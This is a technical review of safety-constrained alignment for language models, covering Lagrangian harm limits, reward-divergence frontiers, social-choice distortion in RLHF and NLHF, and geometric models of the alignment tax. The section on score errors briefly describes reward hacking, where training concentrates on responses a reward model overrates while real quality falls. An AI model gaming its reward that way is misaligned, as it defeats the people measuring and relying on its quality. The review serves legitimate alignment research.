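The limit also applies to an average over prompts, with the same $\lambda$ for every prompt. At $\lambda = 0.68$, a prompt whose risky response leads by 1 in reward, instead of 0.4, would still get that response 83% of the time, while safer responses to other prompts kept the average within the limit. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) explain in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* that researchers limit the average because a limit on every response is hard to impose on a neural network. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on expected harm can miss rare but severe failures.

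### Four ways to find λ

Safe RLHF searches for $\lambda$ during training. According to Du and colleagues, it uses $r - \lambda c$ as the reward and trains the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It raises $\lambda$ when harm exceeds the limit and lowers it when harm is below the limit. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, object that a partly trained model gives a poor estimate of the harm at the current $\lambda$, so the adjustments can go wrong. Wachi and colleagues add that models trained with Safe RLHF often give harmless but unhelpful responses.

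Huang and colleagues found $\lambda$ before training, which is possible because the function $g$ depends only on samples from the reference model and their scores. They drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, minimised $g$, and then trained a seven-billion-parameter model once for each of several values of $\lambda$. The safety gains predicted from the samples were close to those of the trained models. About 600 prompts were enough for a stable $\lambda$ at reasonably large safety margins. But with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the estimated $\lambda$ was too high when the limit was strict, probably because small samples contain few of the very safe responses that a strict limit requires.

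Du and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the solution formula to express reward in terms of the model's probabilities. If a model is optimal for some reward, the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt is $\beta$ times the difference in the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed each response's probability. Du and colleagues first train a model on helpfulness comparisons and use its probabilities to calculate the rewards. For a given $\lambda$, they then use the same formula to express harm in terms of those rewards and the final model's probabilities, and fit the final model to comparisons of harm. They repeat this step over several rounds. The method trains two models, while Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and the final model.

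Lagrangian reward augmentation (LARA), the method of Chittepu and colleagues, doesn't change the model's weights. The researchers sample 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts and find $\lambda$ by binary search, which works because expected harm never rises as $\lambda$ rises. When a new prompt arrives, the system can draw 20 responses and return the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$. This is a version of best-of-N sampling, with $N = 20$ and $r - \lambda c$ as the score.

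### A measured price of safety

Chittepu and colleagues tried a series of limits on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, using best-of-20 sampling and prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset for testing harmful responses. Lower harm scores are safer. They plot helpfulness without tabulating it, but their selection rule bounds the loss. The system picks the response with the highest $r - \lambda c$, so it never gives up more than $\lambda$ in reward per unit of harm avoided, and it never rejects a safer response that would lose less than that. The best-of-N selection rule has no KL penalty, so here $\lambda$ reflects only the reward given up. The last column uses these bounds and assumes that sampling noise is small.

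| Harm limit | λ | Measured harm | Reward lost since λ = 0 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 | 0 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 | 0 to 0.01 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 | 0.23 to 0.63 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 | 0.47 to 3.11 |
| −5.00 | infeasible | | |

The first reductions in harm barely lower reward, but further reductions lower it steeply near the limit of what the model can do. Chittepu and colleagues trained their reward model on comparisons, so a gap in scores predicts which response people would prefer. With a gap of 0.22, they would choose the higher-scoring response about 55% of the time, so the loss at a limit of −4 is small. Best-of-N cannot reach a limit of −5 because it can only choose among responses that the base model writes. A policy that refuses everything satisfies Slater's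 condition in theory, but refusals may almost never appear among 20 samples.

Chittepu and colleagues deliberately used the upper end of a confidence interval for $\lambda$, and this caution probably explains part of the gap between the limit of −4 and the measured harm of −4.131. By the same bounds, that gap of 0.131 reduced reward by between 0.03 and 0.08, a sizeable share of the total loss.

These figures depend on the reward and cost models. When GPT-4o-mini rated the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, its ratings barely changed with $\lambda$. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the two specialised scoring models. A judge that merges helpfulness and harmlessness into general quality would miss a trade-off between them. But the ratings may also have stayed flat simply because the differences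 in score were too small to matter to a reader.

### The most reward for a given divergence

The training algorithm can also hold reward down, even with no limit on harm. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) works out the most reward any method could gain for a given KL divergence.

They start from the optimal policy for a reward $r$ with no harm limit, here $\pi_0$. Its formula rearranges to $r = \beta \ln(\pi_0/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \ln Z_0$. Averaging both sides under $\pi_0$, then under the reference, and subtracting gives the gain in expected reward:

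$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta\left[ D_{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_0) \right]$$

In the two-response example above, the divergences are 0.328 and 0.434 nats. Multiplying their sum by 0.2 gives 0.152, which is the rise in reward from 0.8 to 0.952. No other policy with a divergence of 0.328 nats could gain more reward, because its regularised objective would then exceed the optimum. Repeating the calculation for many values of $\beta$ traces a Pareto frontier between reward and divergence.

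For small changes, the formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues reduces to a square-root law, with a gain of about $\sqrt{2\,\text{Var}(r)\,D_{KL}}$, where the variance is taken under the reference model. In the example, this approximation gives 0.162, not far from 0.152. Their claim that the formula disproves an earlier belief that reward grows with the square root of KL divergence therefore seems too strong.

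A developer can also estimate the frontier before any training, just by sampling responses from the reference model and scoring them. This works because the gain equals the covariance, under the reference model, between a response's reward and the factor by which the optimal policy multiplies that response's probability. In most of Monteiro Paes and colleagues' tests, fewer than a thousand samples per prompt gave a stable estimate, although small values of $\beta$ needed more.

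Best-of-N has a known place on the divergence axis. Rank the reference model's responses by score and let $u$ be a response's percentile, from 0 to 1. The best of N independent draws falls at percentile $u$ with density $N u^{N-1}$, compared with a density of 1 for a single draw. If no two responses tie, the KL divergence is therefore

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln\!\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

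Real responses are discrete, which can only lower the divergence, so the formula is an upper bound. It gives 0.19 nats for N = 2, 2.05 for N = 20 and 8.2 for N = 10,000. Doubling a large N adds only about 0.69 nats.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-N with PPO and GRPO, another common reinforcement learning algorithm. They tested a seven-billion-parameter model on writing safe responses and a one-billion-parameter model on summarising Reddit posts. Best-of-N was on or near the frontier at every divergence they tested. PPO and GRPO stayed well below it, even with the best settings from an extensive search, and achieved only a fraction of the possible gain. At a given reward, the two training algorithms therefore had considerable excess distortion.

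This doesn't make best-of-N the better choice in practice. Drawing 20 responses instead of one takes 1,900% more computing, which is how Leike measures a performance tax. Best-of-20 can also diverge from the original model by at most 2.05 nats, while a trained model can move much further. That may be why Chittepu and colleagues found the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness in a model trained by Safe RLHF, which uses PPO, with best-of-20 some way behind. Their comparison did not hold divergence fixed.

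### Dividing a loss between constraint and algorithm

The same mathematics can divide a measured loss into a part that the constraint requires and a part that the algorithm adds. Let $J(\pi)$ be the regularised objective of a policy that respects the limit, and let $\pi^*$ be the best such policy. The identity from the start of this section gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \lambda^*\left(b - \mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\right)$$

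An algorithm can lose value by choosing the wrong mix of responses or by leaving some of the harm allowance unused. Suppose the harm limit is 0.2 and the algorithm produces a model that gives the risky response only 10% of the time. The regularised objective is then 0.566, which is 0.320 below the reward-only optimum. The limit accounts for 0.245 of this drop, the unused allowance for 0.068, and the wrong mix for 0.007.

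Most experiments compare two trained models, neither of which is optimal. Suppose reward-only training stops early, with the probability of the risky response at 0.7 and a reward of 0.88, while constrained training overshoots, reducing the probability to 0.1 and the reward to 0.64. The measured loss is 0.24. The limit requires a loss of 0.27, so the experiment understates the loss, even though the constrained model is 0.04 below the best permitted reward. If reward-only training had reached the optimum, the measured loss for the same constrained model would have been 0.31. The shortfalls that Monteiro Paes and colleagues found for PPO and GRPO are large enough for such errors to matter, and an algorithm may fall short by different amounts with and without a constraint.

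Chittepu and colleagues' results include a clear case of helpfulness lost because of the algorithm. When they also used $r - \lambda c$ to guide the Llama model token by token, all three guided methods were less helpful and less harmful than the model before any alignment. Best-of-20 sampling with the same scores did much better on helpfulness. The researchers attribute the difference between the guided methods to how each one scores unfinished text. The weakest used a reward model trained only on complete responses.

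A developer could get a fairer estimate of the reward lost to the constraint itself without training a model. The covariance formula still holds when one score sets the tilt and another measures the result. The developer could tilt the reference samples by $r - \lambda c$, measure $r$, and compare it with the $r$ measured after tilting by $r$ alone at the same $\beta$. The difference would be the loss in reward that the constraint requires, to the extent that the scores are accurate.

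### When the scores are wrong

If a reward model overrates a response by $\varepsilon$, training multiplies that response's probability by an extra $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$ before rescaling. An error of 0.1 gives a factor of 1.6 at $\beta = 0.2$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this to explain reward hacking, in which a model's score keeps rising while its real quality falls. When $\beta$ is small, training can concentrate probability on the responses the reward model overrates most.

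Errors in the harm score distort the measured loss of reward from a constraint. Suppose the cost model scores the risky response at 0.5 instead of 1. A limit of 0.2 then permits that response 40% of the time, so true harm is twice the limit, and the constraint appears to reduce reward by 0.19 instead of 0.27. If the error is instead a harm score of 0.1 for the safe response, the limit permits the risky response only 11% of the time, and the AI loses more reward to be safer than the limit was meant to require. A score above 0.2 for the safe response would make the limit impossible to meet.

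An error in the reward model can leave the policy unchanged but still distort $\lambda$, the estimated reward gained per unit of loosening the limit. If the reward model overrates the risky response by 0.1, the limit still holds that response's probability at 0.2, but $\lambda$ rises from 0.68 to 0.78.

Huang and colleagues prove that their method tolerates moderate errors in the reward and harm models. The loss in the objective is at most proportional to the reward model's typical error, and any breach of the limit is at most proportional to the harm model's typical error. The proof assumes that the truly optimal policy also satisfies the limit according to the flawed harm model. Du and colleagues criticise this assumption as hard to verify. The typical errors are also averages over the reference model's responses, and these averages reveal little about the errors on rare responses that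 training makes common.

An absolute limit on the harm score is also hard to set, because the score's zero point can shift from prompt to prompt. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt show which is more harmful, but they don't fix that zero point. Huang and colleagues therefore require the trained model to be safer than the reference model by a set margin, since any shift cancels out when the two models' scores are compared on the same prompt.

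Averaging several reward models helps if their errors are independent. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gap in true reward then shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of models. Their proof assumes that the errors average to zero. For example, if all the models learned from annotators who prefer long responses, averaging would not remove that preference.

### Small differences and large ratios

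The exponential in the solution has an effect even when every score is correct. For two responses to the same prompt, it gives

$$\frac{\pi_\lambda(y_1)}{\pi_\lambda(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2 - \lambda(c_1 - c_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose a model has 1,000 equally likely, equally harmless responses to a prompt. All of them get the same reward except one, which gets 0.1 more.

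| β | Factor for a gap of 0.1 | Probability of the top response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 12.9% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 95.7% |

Putting all the probability on a response that originally had a one-in-a-thousand chance requires a KL divergence of 6.9 nats. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty would be 0.69, far more than the 0.1 gain in reward. At $\beta = 0.01$ the penalty is only 0.069, so the optimal policy gives up nearly all its variety for a gain that a reader might not notice.

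The optimum itself is concentrated, so a better training algorithm would only get closer to it. This concentration can occur without a safety constraint, although a strict one can add to it. At the $\lambda$ of 17.4 that Chittepu and colleagues reached near the edge of feasibility, a difference of 0.01 in harm score counts as much as 0.17 in reward. With $\beta$ at 0.05, that would increase the probability of one of two equally helpful responses relative to the other by a factor of 32, even if the difference in harm was only noise in the cost model. Some of the diversity loss measured after safety training may therefore come from a low $\beta$ or from meaningless differences in the scores. Responses with equal scores keep their original relative probabilities at any $\beta$, so a reward model that ignored differences too small for people to care about would preserve more variety.

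## Losses when one model must serve people who disagree

In the previous section, each response had a single reward, but people may value the same response very differently. A reward model usually learns from many people's comparisons, so fitting it also settles how much each person's preferences count. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang (2025) study how much this can reduce average utility. They measure the loss with social-choice distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a method delivers. A model's distance from its reference model doesn't determine this ratio, so even a model that stays close to its reference can have a high one.

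### What a comparison leaves out

Suppose users ask how much of a common painkiller an adult can safely take. The model can either state the maximum dose or tell them to ask a pharmacist. Four users in ten are caring for someone at home in the middle of the night, and they get a utility of 1 from the dose and 0 from the advice. The other six are idly curious and slightly prefer the advice, with a utility of 0.1 from it and 0 from the dose.

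If everyone always picks the reply they prefer, the advice wins 60% of comparisons. A developer who follows that result delivers an average utility of 0.06, while stating the dose would have delivered 0.4, or 6.7 times as much. The comparisons would be the same if the six valued the advice at 1, but then the advice would be the right choice. If they valued it at only 0.01, stating the dose would deliver 67 times as much, and this ratio has no upper limit.

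Real people are less consistent, and this turns out to help. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring response $x$ to response $y$ is

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x) - u(y))\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Each person has their own utilities $u$, between 0 and 1, but everyone has the same $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ means more decisive choices. The previous section used $\beta$ for a different quantity, the weight of the KL penalty.

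With $\beta$ at 4.6, someone picks a worthless reply over an ideal one only 1% of the time. The curious users, whose two options differ by 0.1, pick the advice 61% of the time. Weak preferences produce nearly random choices, so the noise carries some information about how strong a preference is. In the painkiller example, the dose now wins 63% of comparisons.

But the correction is incomplete. If carers make up 15% of users, stating the dose still has the higher average utility, 0.15 against 0.085, but it wins only 48% of comparisons. It has the higher average utility whenever carers exceed 9.1% of users, but it wins a majority of comparisons only when they exceed 18.7%. Just below 18.7%, stating the dose has 2.30 times the average utility of the response the majority prefers.

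The shortfall occurs because $\sigma$ flattens as preferences grow stronger. A utility difference of 0.1 moves a person's probability of choosing an option 11.3 percentage points from an even split. A difference ten times as large moves it 49 points, only 4.3 times as far. The carers' need therefore counts for less than half of what it should, relative to everyone else's mild preference.

### The best possible guarantee

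For a method $f$, the formal definition is

$$\text{dist}(f) = \sup\; \frac{\max_{\pi:\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \tau}\; \text{AvgUtil}(\pi)}{\text{AvgUtil}(f)}$$

The supremum covers every population, reference model and KL limit $\tau$, and the number of comparisons grows without bound. The method must stay within the same limit $\tau$ as the benchmark policy in the numerator.

Gölz and colleagues fix this limit in advance. If it were set instead by how far the method's own output is from the reference, a method that never changed the model would score a perfect 1, because it would be compared only with itself. Developers normally use a KL penalty instead of a limit, and for a penalised method the paper's guarantee covers only policies no further from the reference than the output. The guarantee therefore doesn't show whether the penalty was too strong.

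If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below

$$\frac{\beta/4}{\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12} = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

For large $\beta$ this is $(\tfrac12 + o(1))\beta$, or close to $\beta/2$. An example shows why. Suppose carers make up 18.7% of users, and the one reply that states the dose is among a great many equally good versions of the advice. Every pair of replies then splits the population evenly, so the data don't distinguish the reply with the dose from the others, and no method can do better than guessing. The ratio approaches 2.30, and it rises to 2.34 as the curious users' preference and the share of carers shrink together.

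Several comparisons from the same person could help a method identify the people who care. Even then, the bound holds for any method that gives at most an equal share of probability to a response that loses to every other response. Both RLHF and Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) meet this condition.

NLHF achieves the bound exactly. It sets up a game in which two players each choose a policy within the KL limit, and a player scores when a random user prefers that player's response. The method returns an equilibrium strategy, a policy that no other permitted policy can beat more than half the time on average. The proof uses one inequality, which holds for any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1:

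$$\sigma(\beta(u - v)) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,u - \left(\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12\right)v$$

Let $u$ be a user's utility for the NLHF policy's response and $v$ their utility for the best permitted policy's response. Averaged over users and responses, the left side is at least zero because the NLHF policy wins at least half of these comparisons. The right side is therefore also at least zero, and rearranging it gives the bound. The argument holds however often people compared each pair, provided there are enough comparisons to estimate every win rate.

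Gölz and colleagues illustrate the result with a $\beta$ of about 4.6, which gives 2.34. They call this "quite reasonable" for a worst case, but it means users might get only 43% of the average utility they could have had. The table adds other values of $\beta$, along with the range the paper's formulas allow for RLHF's worst case without a KL limit.

| β | Chance of picking a worthless reply over an ideal one | NLHF (best possible) | RLHF, no KL limit |
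|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 3.15 to 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

### How RLHF can do much worse

RLHF fits one reward per response to everybody's choices. With enough data, these rewards rank responses by their Borda score, which is the chance that a response beats a random one from the comparison data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this rule favours responses most people find acceptable over responses that divide them, which can reward blandness. The rule can also fail to rank first a response that would beat every other one head to head, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. In this setting, DPO reaches the same policy as RLHF for the same KL penalty, so it has the same social-choice distortion.

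A KL limit can make RLHF's loss far larger, because it may prevent the model from giving the response with the highest reward and force it to choose between responses that RLHF has ranked wrongly. Suppose a model answers questions about a medicine, and its developers reuse comparisons of responses from a larger model that nearly always writes a full guide. Most users value the guide at 1, a short summary at 0.1 and a note for kidney patients at 0. One user in 80 has kidney disease and values the note at 1 and the other two responses at 0.

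With $\beta$ at 4.6, the note beats the guide 2.23% of the time and the summary beats it 2.18% of the time. If the data rarely compare the short replies with each other, RLHF gives the note a higher reward than the summary. Suppose the model in training splits its replies evenly between the summary and the note, and has essentially no chance of writing the guide. A KL limit of 0.7 nats lets it switch entirely to either one. RLHF chooses the note, although the summary's average utility is 7.9 times as high (0.099 against 0.0125). That ratio is higher than RLHF could reach at this $\beta$ without a KL limit. NLHF would choose the summary, because it compares the two replies the model can give, and users prefer the summary 61% of the time.

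In the version of this example that Gölz and colleagues use in their proof, the ratio grows exponentially with $\beta$ and is about 220 at $\beta = 10$. If developers don't draw the two responses in each pair independently, RLHF's ratio has no upper limit at any $\beta$. Gölz and colleagues see a similar risk for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by fitting the same kind of single reward to users' votes, because the site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

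The medicine example requires an extreme mismatch between the comparisons and the model. If the model had even a one-in-a-million chance of writing the guide, a policy within 0.7 nats could write it about 7% of the time, and RLHF would move towards writing the guide because the guide has the highest reward. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do under a KL limit when the comparisons use the reference model's own responses, so the exponential result may have little bearing on developers who collect their data that way.

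Milder mismatches can arise by accident. Halpern and colleagues note that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, which can shift the rewards RLHF learns. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that under maximal lotteries, the voting rule behind NLHF, exact copies of an answer only share the probability it would have had alone. But it also finds that the rule's output can change sharply when the mix of people changes slightly, so NLHF's guarantee may not carry over from the people who supplied the comparisons to those who use the product.

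### Worst cases and ordinary populations

These bounds come from populations in which a few people care about only one response and everyone else barely cares. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) proves something similar for an older setting in which people rank all the options. The worst ratio there always occurs in some population where each person values a few top options equally and gets nothing from the rest. Most real disagreements are probably less extreme.

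The ratio also depends on where zero utility is set, which can't be inferred from comparisons because choices depend only on differences in utility. Suppose that even a poor reply about the painkiller is worth something, so that each utility $u$ becomes $0.5 + 0.5u$. If $\beta$ also doubles to 9.2, everyone's choice probabilities stay the same. But the ratio falls from 2.30 to 1.10, while the best possible guarantee rises from 2.34 to 4.60. The guaranteed ratio can therefore be large even when the actual loss is small.

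Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. The higher-rated coffee always won, which corresponds to an infinite $\beta$, where the theory gives no guarantee. They then measured ratios by comparing each policy with the best single policy for each of six overlapping groups, such as coffee experts or people with children. NLHF's worst group had an average ratio of 1.28. Choosing a coffee at random did better, at 1.12, because NLHF had raised average utility over the whole population while leaving some groups worse off.

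Their method learns a policy that depends on a user's groups, and reduced the worst ratio to 1.08. In theory, it matches NLHF's guarantee for every group at once, and the ratio approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite response that the KL limit allows. A second test used a language model to simulate ratings of six answers to a question. The worst ratio was 1.36 for NLHF and 1.07 for the group method. Both studies are small and exploratory, and neither compares RLHF with the other methods, so they can't be used to estimate RLHF's typical loss.

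The ratio can be 1 even when serving everyone with one model lowers average utility, because the benchmark must also be a shared policy. If half the users value only one response and half value only another, any shared policy has an average utility of 0.5, so the ratio is 1. Brodkey and colleagues point out that giving each half its preferred response would double the average.

Collecting many comparisons from each person could also help, because a developer could then estimate how strongly that person felt. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (2026) shows that knowing how strong preferences are can lower the worst-case ratio in a voting model where utility depends on distance, though the result doesn't cover language models.

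Average utility can still be high when a few people suffer a serious loss. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, calculate how a model's choices affect each person, then maximise average welfare subject to a limit on the harm to any individual or group. In the painkiller example, such a limit could protect the carers even if they were only 5% of users and the advice had the higher average utility. The method assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of a response. It also needs an estimate of those weights for each person or group, which pooled, anonymous comparisons don't provide.

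## Geometric models of shared safety and capability features

Conditioning a model on safety would leave its answers to maths questions unchanged, because none of them were unsafe. Real safety training is rarely so selective, because a network uses the same weights for every prompt. If training adjusts a weight to make the model refuse requests for bomb recipes, and that weight also helps to solve equations, maths scores can fall even though the safety data contained no maths.

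Several researchers model the features shared by safety and capability geometrically. Each layer of a language model represents the text it is processing as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, which define a point in a space with that many dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept such as "this request is harmful" corresponds to a direction in that space. Training can move the point along the safety direction without changing its position along the maths direction only if the two directions are perpendicular.

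### Young's frontier

Young considers one layer of the network. A unit vector $v$ gives the safety direction, and a unit vector $c$ gives the direction in which a capability score rises fastest. Safety training shifts the representation by a vector $\delta$ of length at most $B$. This limit stands in for RLHF's KL penalty, since the divergence caused by a small shift grows roughly with the square of its length. The safety gain is $\Delta_S = v \cdot \delta$, and the change in capability is $\Delta_C = c \cdot \delta$.

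Let $\alpha$ be the angle between $v$ and $c$, and let $n$ be the unit vector perpendicular to $c$ in the plane that contains both. Then $v = c\cos\alpha + n\sin\alpha$. A shift that changes capability by $\Delta_C$ has a component of $\Delta_C$ along $c$, so by Pythagoras its component along $n$ is at most $\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$. The largest possible safety gain is therefore

$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$$

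Suppose $B$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 120°. A shift that leaves capability unchanged can raise safety by up to sin 120°, or 0.87. The maximum gain is 1, from a shift straight along $v$, which changes capability by cos 120°, or −0.5. The last 0.13 of safety therefore requires giving up 0.5 of capability. The first 0.25 of that loss adds 0.10 to safety, and the second 0.25 adds only 0.04.

At 60°, a shift that leaves capability unchanged again raises safety by 0.87, but the shift that raises safety by 1 now raises capability by 0.5.

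### A tax rate without a sign

Young defines the tax rate $\tau$ as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the capability subspace, the space spanned by all the capability directions. With a single capability, $\tau = \cos^2\alpha$, so $\tau$ is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°. In the table, $B = 1$.

| Angle | τ | Most safety with capability unchanged | Most safety without a fall in capability | Capability change at maximum safety |
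|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180° | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

Squaring the cosine removes its sign, which distinguishes safety gains that reduce capability from those that increase it. Young interprets $\tau = 1$ as meaning that "any safety gain requires capability loss". That is true at 180°, but at 0° the formula reduces to $\Delta_S = \Delta_C$, so safety and capability rise together. Young nevertheless describes angles near 0° as the hardest case, possibly because Young is considering a dangerous capability that developers want to remove. In that case $v$ would have to point towards danger, but under the definition of $\Delta_S$ it points towards safety.

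Young allows for a negative tax, showing in a corollary that a capability improvement adds to safety if it has a positive component along $v$. In the most favourable case, the improvement points almost exactly along $v$. But then $v$ lies almost entirely within the capability subspace, so the tax rate $\tau$ is close to 1, as it is in the worst case for a positive tax.

Young's formula for tax-free safety, $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$, has a related problem. It gives the values in the third column of the table, where capability can neither rise nor fall. A developer would presumably care about the fourth column, where the full safety gain is possible without losing capability at any angle of 90° or less.

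Reporting $v \cdot c$ with its sign would fix both problems, but it wouldn't predict how far test scores drop. Young scales every capability direction to length 1, which removes the information about how steeply the score changes along it. Scores for two skills at the same angle to safety can therefore drop by very different amounts.

The angle also depends on how much divergence each kind of shift produces. For example, the directions $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $c = (-1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ are perpendicular. If a shift along the first axis produces 100 times as much divergence as an equal shift along the second, Young's correction for unequal directions changes the angle from 90° to 11°. If the second axis produces 100 times as much instead, the angle becomes 169°. So measuring the two directions inside a model isn't enough to tell whether safety will leave capability unchanged, improve it or greatly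 reduce it.

Young also applies the frontier to pairs of safety goals and argues that holding a capability fixed can ease a conflict between them if pursuing one goal raises the capability and pursuing the other lowers it. But the apparent improvement comes from a change of scale, since an added constraint can't make new combinations of gains possible. Suppose two perpendicular safety goals have cosines of 0.6 and −0.6 with a capability. Holding the capability fixed raises the best equal gain on both goals from 0.71 to 0.88 by Young's measure, which expresses each gain as a share of the largest gain still available. That largest gain falls from 1 to 0.8, so the actual gain is 0.71 in both cases.

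### Does width remove the tax?

Larger models usually have wider layers, and so more dimensions. Young argues that $\tau$ has an irreducible part, which comes from the tasks themselves, and a part that shrinks with width. Persuasive writing may have an irreducible overlap with safety because it uses the same skills as manipulation, such as working out what a reader believes. Other overlaps exist only because a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features cannot all be perpendicular.

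The squared cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages $1/d$, so chance overlaps from $m$ capabilities unrelated to safety add about $m/d$ to $\tau$. For 100 such capabilities, that is 0.10 at a width of $d = 1{,}024$ and 0.02 at $d = 4{,}096$.

This result assumes that unrelated features point in random directions, and Young acknowledges that real networks learn structured ones. The number of capabilities must grow more slowly than the width, or the chance part never disappears. The capabilities must also be nearly perpendicular to one another, which seems unlikely for skills such as maths and coding. If maths and coding lay in the same direction, with a squared cosine of 0.2 to safety, the true $\tau$ would be 0.2, but Young's sum for the irreducible part would count the overlap twice and give 0.4.

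A chance overlap is as likely to be positive as negative, so a push towards safety should improve about half of the unrelated capabilities. $\tau$ doesn't show this because it omits the sign. The typical change in each capability is $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the budget, or 1.6% at a width of 4,096. Quadrupling the width cuts the chance part of $\tau$ by three quarters but only halves these changes.

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, uses pretrained models to make the much stronger claim that the alignment tax is a "projection artifact" that appears only when width is ignored. In Pythia, a family of eight models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, the larger models do better on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, and worse on TruthfulQA, a test of avoiding common falsehoods. The correlation between the two scores is −0.989. When Amin divides both scores by the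 model's width relative to the smallest Pythia, the correlation becomes +0.963. The same adjustment reverses the correlation in four other families.

Dividing by a shared number that grows with model size can produce this reversal by itself. In the invented scores below, truthfulness falls steadily as reasoning rises.

| Width | Divisor | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Reasoning, divided | Truthfulness, divided |
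|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 40 | 45 | 20 | 22.5 |
| 2,048 | 4 | 50 | 40 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 4,096 | 8 | 60 | 35 | 7.5 | 4.4 |

The correlation is −1 before the division and +0.98 after it, although the models are the same. The divisor grows eightfold while reasoning only doubles, so both adjusted scores mostly reflect the divisor, and the adjusted reasoning score falls as the models get better at reasoning.

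Amin admits that a shared divisor can create a spurious correlation, and offers separate evidence that narrow output layers are the bottleneck, based on the cosine similarity between a model's average internal activity on reasoning prompts and on truthfulness prompts. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia, the similarity drops from 0.725 in the hidden layers to 0.639 at the output, and a wider output layer raises it to 0.805. But in the 410-million-parameter Pythia, which Amin also classes as showing the tax, the output layer increases the similarity, so the bottleneck is missing there and can't explain the tax in small models generally. Similar internal activity on two sets of prompts also doesn't show that the model can do well on both.

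Even if this result were sound, it would not show whether wider models lose less performance from safety training. The Pythia comparison measures how two abilities change as models grow, and it involves no safety constraint. To test this, researchers would have to apply the same safety training to models of different widths and measure how much performance each one loses.

### Looking for the overlap

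Young links the theory in retrospect to several earlier experiments. In one, Mou and colleagues trained for safety by changing only a few directions in the weights, and capabilities stayed within 1% of their original level. Young calls this consistent with the theory, which gives about 0.2% for an update with eight directions in a 4,096-dimensional space. But the 0.2% is the average share of a capability direction's squared length that lies within those eight directions, while the 1% is a change in test results. Methods that project safety updates away from capability gradients, such as the one in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), use the same geometric model but don't test whether its frontier is right.

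A direct test would measure the angles before safety training, predict the loss on each task, and compare the predictions with the results. Young proposes measuring each task's tax rate across a family of models of different sizes, but leaves the experiment to future work.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) shows that losses can differ greatly between tasks. After the same preference training, accuracy fell by 0.55 points on an extraction task, 3.52 on a JSON task and 30.16 on a routing task. The routing task had the largest loss in all eight training runs. This fits a theory with a separate tax rate for each task, but without measured angles it also fits many other explanations. The paper notes that the ordering roughly follows how well each task's format matched the preference data.

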